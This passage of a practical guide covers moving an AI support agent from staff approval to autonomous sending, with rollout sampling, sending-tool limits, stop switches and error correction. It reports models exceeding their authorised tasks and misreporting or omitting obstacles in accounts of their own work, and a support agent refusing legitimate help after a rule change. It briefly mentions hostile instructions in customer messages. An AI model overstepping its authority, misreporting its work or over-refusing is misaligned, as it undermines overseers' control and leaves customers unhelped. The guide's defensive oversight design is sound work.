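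The acceptance rate is still useful for estimating how much time approval saves, since staff have to edit or rewrite the drafts they don't accept. Comparing rates across message categories shows where drafts cause the most work. A sudden drop also deserves attention, because a changed policy or a broken tool is a more likely cause than staff suddenly becoming more demanding. But a rejected greeting lowers the rate as much as a rejected promise of $400, so the rate can't show whether severe errors stay within their limits.

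To decide whether the agent can send messages without approval, the retailer needs blind scores for a random sample of the agent's original drafts, including those that staff accepted, and must compare them with the limits it set beforehand. If it scores only the messages customers received, it will credit the agent with staff's corrections. Because customers are now replying to the agent's own text, the retailer can also score whole conversations in which staff accepted every draft, although these will tend to be the easier ones.

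A critic trained on staff's decisions can also learn their mistakes. If reviewers let through most improper promises but reject drafts with a clumsy greeting, the critic will learn to do the same, and high precision will mean only that it agrees with them. The retailer can reduce this problem by training the critic on blind scores instead, with planted errors among the examples. It should then test the critic on cases scored against the customer's record, because a test based on past approvals would count every error that staff missed as a correct message.

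## Going live, checking sent messages and withdrawing permission

While staff approved every message, they could notice sending errors, such as the software delivering a reply twice or attaching it to the wrong conversation. Once the agent has permission to send, nobody is watching for these errors, and a single fault can affect every message. The retailer should therefore begin with a small share of one category and write down beforehand what will make it widen that share or stop.

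### The first two weeks

Delivery status is the natural place to start. The retailer receives about 300 delivery questions a day, and a short rollout could look like this if every draft scores above the threshold:

| Share the agent answers | Replies sent a day | Replies staff read afterwards | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5%, for one week | 15 | All | No severe error, and every reply reached the right customer once |
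| 25%, for one week | 75 | All | No severe error, and no clear rise in customers who write again |
| 100% | 300 | 50 | None; the agent stays at this level while the checks pass |

The retailer should pick customers at random. If it gives the agent only easy questions or quiet hours, the results won't carry over to harder questions or busier hours. Nubank could launch versions of its agent at 1% of traffic because it has so many customers, but 1% of the retailer's delivery questions is only three a day.

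The small share limits the damage from faults that affect many messages. If the software sends every reply twice, that annoys 15 customers on the first day instead of 300. Staff have to read more replies to find rarer faults. A fault that affects one reply in 200 has a 41% chance of appearing among the first week's 105 replies, and a 96% chance by the end of the second week, when staff have read 630.

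Comparing repeat contacts also takes time. If 10% of customers normally write again, the difference in repeat-contact rates between the agent's customers and the staff's can shift by chance by about six percentage points in the first week and three in the second. Waiting longer would make the comparison clearer, but each extra week at 25% costs the retailer about $3,150 in staff time it could have saved.

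Salesforce followed a similar plan when it put a support agent, Agentforce, on its own help site in autumn 2024. The company sells Agentforce, so its account is partly advertising, though unusually open about early mistakes. Salesforce's *When AI Agents Join the Customer Support Team* describes a four-week rollout that began with 10% of logged-in users. The first week produced fewer than 150 conversations, which the team reviewed by hand.

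The agent misread some product names, assuming that customers who mentioned "live chat" wanted to talk to a person. It also recommended a competitor's product to a customer, so the team told it not to discuss competitors, and it then refused to help someone connect Salesforce to Microsoft Teams. When asked about a recent software update, it cited release notes from 2018. The team deleted articles nobody had used for a year and replaced some of the agent's prohibitions with general guidance, such as telling it to act in Salesforce's best interest. The Microsoft Teams case is a good reason to rerun the tests after every fix, including on questions the agent used to answer correctly.

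A few weeks after the launch, Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, told the team that it was being too conservative, and the team sped up the rollout. Ten months after the launch, the agent was handling 45,000 conversations a week, at least 300 times as many as in the first week, with a resolution rate of around 85%. Salesforce doesn't explain how it counts a resolved conversation or report how many answers were wrong, so it's unclear from its account whether Benioff was right. At 45,000 conversations a week, a fault that occurs in one out of 1,000 conversations affects 45 customers a week, and a sample of 150 conversations would have had only a 14% chance of including it. But Salesforce's customers could always choose a person instead of the agent, which made its early mistakes easier to escape.

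### Limits in the sending tool

Telling the agent to act in the company's best interest may make its answers more natural, but it doesn't limit what the agent can promise or whom it can write to. The retailer should build those limits into the software that delivers messages.

Even the newest models don't reliably stay within the limits of their instructions. In late September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that, in internal tests, the model tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. In some tests, it also didn't accurately report what it had done.

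OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, nearly two months after it scrapped that release, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). The successor hasn't removed the problem entirely. OpenAI's own assessment, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, found that the new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes several layers of protection, so that if one fails, others can prevent or limit harm. This is a good reason not to rely on a support agent's instructions alone, although none of it measures how often such an agent would exceed its authority.

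For delivery status, the sending tool could enforce these limits:

| Limit | What the tool does | What it can't prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed categories | Delivers only messages that separate software has classed as delivery status | An answer to a complaint that the software has misclassified |
| Allowed recipients | Uses the customer's address from the case and rejects any other | A wrong message to the right customer |
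| Caps | Stops after 60 messages in an hour, or three to one customer in a day | Harm from the messages below the cap |
| Holding period | Delays each email for ten minutes and compares its dates and amounts with the record | Errors that the comparison doesn't cover |
| Stop switch | Blocks the category and deletes messages still on hold | Harm from messages already delivered |
| Log | Stores the text, recipient, time, category, agent version and sources of every message | Any error, although it helps staff correct errors later |

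The agent shouldn't choose the category itself, because it could then label a refund promise as a delivery update. The tool can also block any delivery reply that mentions a refund, voucher or discount and send it to staff. This will hold up some harmless messages, but reviewing each one takes only a minute.

The cap should be well above normal traffic. The retailer sends 300 delivery replies a day, an average of about 13 an hour, so a cap of 60 an hour leaves room for busy periods. If a fault made the agent write to all 40,000 customers, only 60 would receive a message in the first hour, which would give staff time to react. Planned notices to the whole list need a separate tool that works only after two people have approved the text and the recipients.

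A ten-minute hold gives the software time to check each message, but it makes the stop switch little more useful, because only about two delivery replies are waiting at any moment. An hour's hold on a notice to 40,000 people could stop a mistake from reaching any of them.

The stop switch should be separate from the agent's code and should block sending if the switch fails. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that OpenAI's system for stopping research jobs works this way. The sending tool should write the log, because an agent's account of its own work may omit what the retailer needs to know.

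Customers' messages can contain hostile instructions meant to change what the agent does. Ordinary shadow traffic rarely includes any, so the retailer needs a separate security test before the agent goes live.

### Reading a sample of sent messages

Langfuse points out that once an agent sends replies automatically, nobody edits them before customers see them, so the company can't learn from the edits. The retailer therefore has to read some of the messages after they have gone out.

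Suppose staff read a random 50 of the 300 delivery replies each day, and the rate of severe errors rises to 2%. The agent then sends about six replies with severe errors a day. The chance that none of them is in the day's sample is 0.98<sup>50</sup>, or 36%, so staff have a 64% chance of seeing at least one on the first day. After three days, they have read 150 replies and the chance has risen to 95%, but the agent has sent about 18 replies with severe errors.

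| Replies read a day | Cost a month | Chance of seeing a severe error on the first day | Days until the chance reaches 95% | Severe errors sent by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $300 | 18% | 15 | 90 |
| 50 | $1,500 | 64% | 3 | 18 |
| 150 | $4,500 | 95% | 1 | 6 |

Checking ten replies a day is enough to find an outdated policy that affects most messages, but not a fault that affects one message in 50. Checking 50 replies a day costs an extra $1,200 a month and prevents about 72 severe errors each time such a fault occurs. If each error costs $100, the larger sample pays for itself when two such faults occur a year.

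The number of wrong messages sent before staff are 95% likely to have seen one depends almost entirely on the share of replies they read. It is roughly 3 divided by that share. If staff read a sixth of the replies, the number is about 18 whether severe errors rise to 1% or 2%, although reaching it takes six days at 1% and three at 2%. The retailer can therefore decide how many wrong messages it is prepared to correct and use that number to calculate the share staff should read.

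These figures assume that readers recognise every severe error they read. If they recognise 80%, the chance of finding one within three days falls from 95% to 91%. If they recognise only about 30%, the share of errors the physicians corrected in AI-drafted replies, it falls to 59%. The retailer should plant errors in this sample too, using invented messages that never go to customers. Staff also have to read the sample on the day the messages go out, since a week's backlog would add seven days to every number in the table.

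If the retailer also uses an LLM judge to flag suspicious messages, it should count those separately from the random sample. They contain more errors than usual, so including them would overstate the agent's error rate.

Customers' behaviour also gives warnings, though usually later. Langfuse recommends tracking how often customers ask for a person and how often they come back after a case has closed. It suggests comparing each category with its own history, because complaints will always produce more handovers than parcel questions. The handover count excludes customers who give up without asking for a person, so a falling rate can mean either better answers or more customers giving up in frustration.

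### When a category loses permission

If staff find a severe error in the sample, the retailer should return the category to approval that day, without waiting to find the cause. Approving 300 delivery replies costs about $300, and reviewing them also shows whether the problem is widespread. If 2% of drafts contained a severe error, reviewers who caught only 70% of them would still have less than a 2% chance of finding none in a full day. An agent that makes a severe error in one reply out of 1,000 would trigger this rule about once every 20 days, which the retailer can afford.

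Other reasons for withdrawing permission are known in advance, so the retailer can write the response into its rules.

| Event | Where the messages go | What restores permission |
|---|---|---|
| A new model version, or new instructions or tools | The new version runs in shadow mode while the old one keeps sending | The tests the first version passed, against the original human baseline |
| A changed policy | Messages about that policy go to approval | Corrected help articles, and drafts that state the new rule correctly |
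| A new product | Questions about it go to approval | Good enough results on those questions |
| A failed check | The category goes to approval, and to shadow mode if staff keep finding severe errors | A known cause, a repair and a new test |
| A faulty data source, such as the tracking system | Messages that depend on it go to approval | Correct data, and a check of replies sent during the fault |
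| A day on which nobody read the sample | The category goes to approval | Someone reads the missed sample |

A new model version needs to be tested too, even though the vendor will normally present it as an improvement. A newer model can be worse in one respect, as GPT-6.2 Astra is in its reports on its own work. If the vendor retires the old version before the new one has passed, staff have to take over the category or approve each message.

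The last event in the table is included because checking can gradually stop. The employee who reads the sample may be ill, or the company may need everyone to answer customers before Christmas. Unless permission lapses automatically, the agent will keep sending messages that nobody checks.

Withdrawing permission should be easier than restoring it. Any team leader in customer support should be able to use the stop switch without asking the people who built the agent, but only the person responsible for customer service should be able to turn sending back on. The agent can keep sending messages in its other categories, much as T-Tech automates some groups of issues while others stay at the approval stage.

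### Correcting a message that has gone out

Fixing the agent doesn't help the customers it has already misinformed. Salesforce explains how it changed its agent's instructions after the agent recommended a competitor, but doesn't say whether anyone contacted the customer. The fictional company in Langfuse's example uses two automatic checks to flag sent replies that could harm its reputation, so that staff can follow up quickly.

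Suppose a reader at the retailer finds a delivery reply that promises a $10 voucher for a late parcel, though no policy provides for one. The team leader stops the agent from sending replies in that category, which also deletes any replies on hold, and staff take over new questions.

Next, staff have to find everyone who received the same promise. The agent will have worded it differently each time, so they should search the log for words such as "voucher", "credit" and "compensation" in every reply since the agent, its tools or its help articles last changed. If that was three days ago, there are 900 replies to search. If 60 of them match, reading those would take an hour, and perhaps 18 would contain the promise. Staff should also read some of the other 840 in case the agent used words they hadn't thought of.

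A person then writes the correction, because the agent may still have the fault that caused the mistake. They should tell the customer which statement was wrong, what is true and what the customer needs to do. Staff should first contact customers who are about to act on the error. For example, a customer wrongly told to wait at home today needs a phone call, but an email is enough for someone wrongly told to expect a voucher next week.

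Compensation depends on what the customer lost or was promised. Honouring 18 vouchers costs $180, which is less than the retailer would spend arguing about them. Honouring 3,000 would cost $30,000, and the retailer would want legal advice before refusing to pay. Cursor's parent company offered refunds after its support agent's mistake.

If the message revealed another customer's data, the retailer should tell that customer and ask the recipient to delete the message, as well as sending the recipient a correction. In the EU, the retailer may also have to report the leak to the data protection authority within 72 hours.

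Finally, the retailer records the cause, the number of recipients, the cost and how long the error went unnoticed. It should add the case to its tests for later versions, as in Langfuse's example. The recorded costs can also replace the estimate of $50 for a wrong delivery reply. If corrections actually cost $200 each, more messages are worth reviewing before they go out.

### Klarna's return to human support

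A company can return a category of messages to human approval only if it still has people to approve them. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, had to rebuild some of that capacity. In early 2024 it launched a customer service chatbot that it said could do the work of more than 700 full-time agents, according to Entrepreneur's *This Fintech Giant Plans to Cut One-Third of Roles By 2030*. IBTimes UK's *AI Layoffs Backfire* reports that Klarna expected the chatbot to add about $40 million a year in profit. Klarna had already frozen most hiring outside engineering by the time of the launch.

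In 2025, Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that giving too much weight to cost had lowered the quality of service. Mezha's *Шведська фінтех-компанія Klarna заявляла, що ШІ замінить службу підтримки*, a Ukrainian-language summary of the interview, reports that Klarna was testing having human support agents work remotely and log in when needed. Siemiatkowski wanted customers to know that they could always speak to a person. The pilot then had only two agents, but Klarna planned to recruit students and people in rural areas.

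Klarna narrowed the AI's role but still uses it. IBTimes UK's *Firms That Replaced Human Workers With AI Are Now Having to Rehire* reports that AI answers routine questions and people handle more complicated problems. The company has kept shrinking, from about 7,000 employees in 2022 to about 3,000 in 2026, and Siemiatkowski expects fewer than 2,000 by 2030. His 2026 examples of jobs that would survive were employees who deal with retailers and business partners, rather than those who answer shoppers.

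The Klarna case is weaker evidence against AI customer service than people often claim. The chatbot reportedly struggled with cases that needed judgement, empathy and problem-solving, which for the retailer means complaints more than delivery questions. The reports contain no error rates by type of message, so nobody outside Klarna can tell whether the chatbot gave wrong answers or just frustrated customers who wanted to talk to a person. Siemiatkowski blamed the priority given to cost, which is a criticism of how Klarna used the chatbot as much as of the chatbot itself.

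Other companies have also rehired. In a survey of 2,000 US hiring managers by the staffing firm Robert Half, also reported by IBTimes UK, 32% said their organisation had cut a job mainly because of AI or automation and later refilled it. Of those, 38% said the work had needed more human oversight or quality control than expected. The survey covered all kinds of jobs, not just customer support.

Klarna has been more cautious with a newer product, a personal assistant for shoppers that drafts email replies. Klarna announced it in November 2026 in *From returns to restaurant bookings* and is admitting only a few people at a time. The assistant is separate from Klarna's customer service agent, and its messages are approved by the user instead of an employee.

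The retailer's staff need 300 hours a month to answer all delivery questions by hand, or 150 to approve the agent's drafts. If the retailer dismisses the two employees who used to do this work, it can't withdraw the agent's permission without making customers wait. It could stop the rollout at 95% and leave the other 5% to staff, about 450 questions a month or 15 hours of work. These replies would keep the human baseline up to date, and several employees would still know how to answer delivery questions. The retailer would also need a way to find another five hours of staff time a day at short notice, for example by postponing other work or paying overtime.
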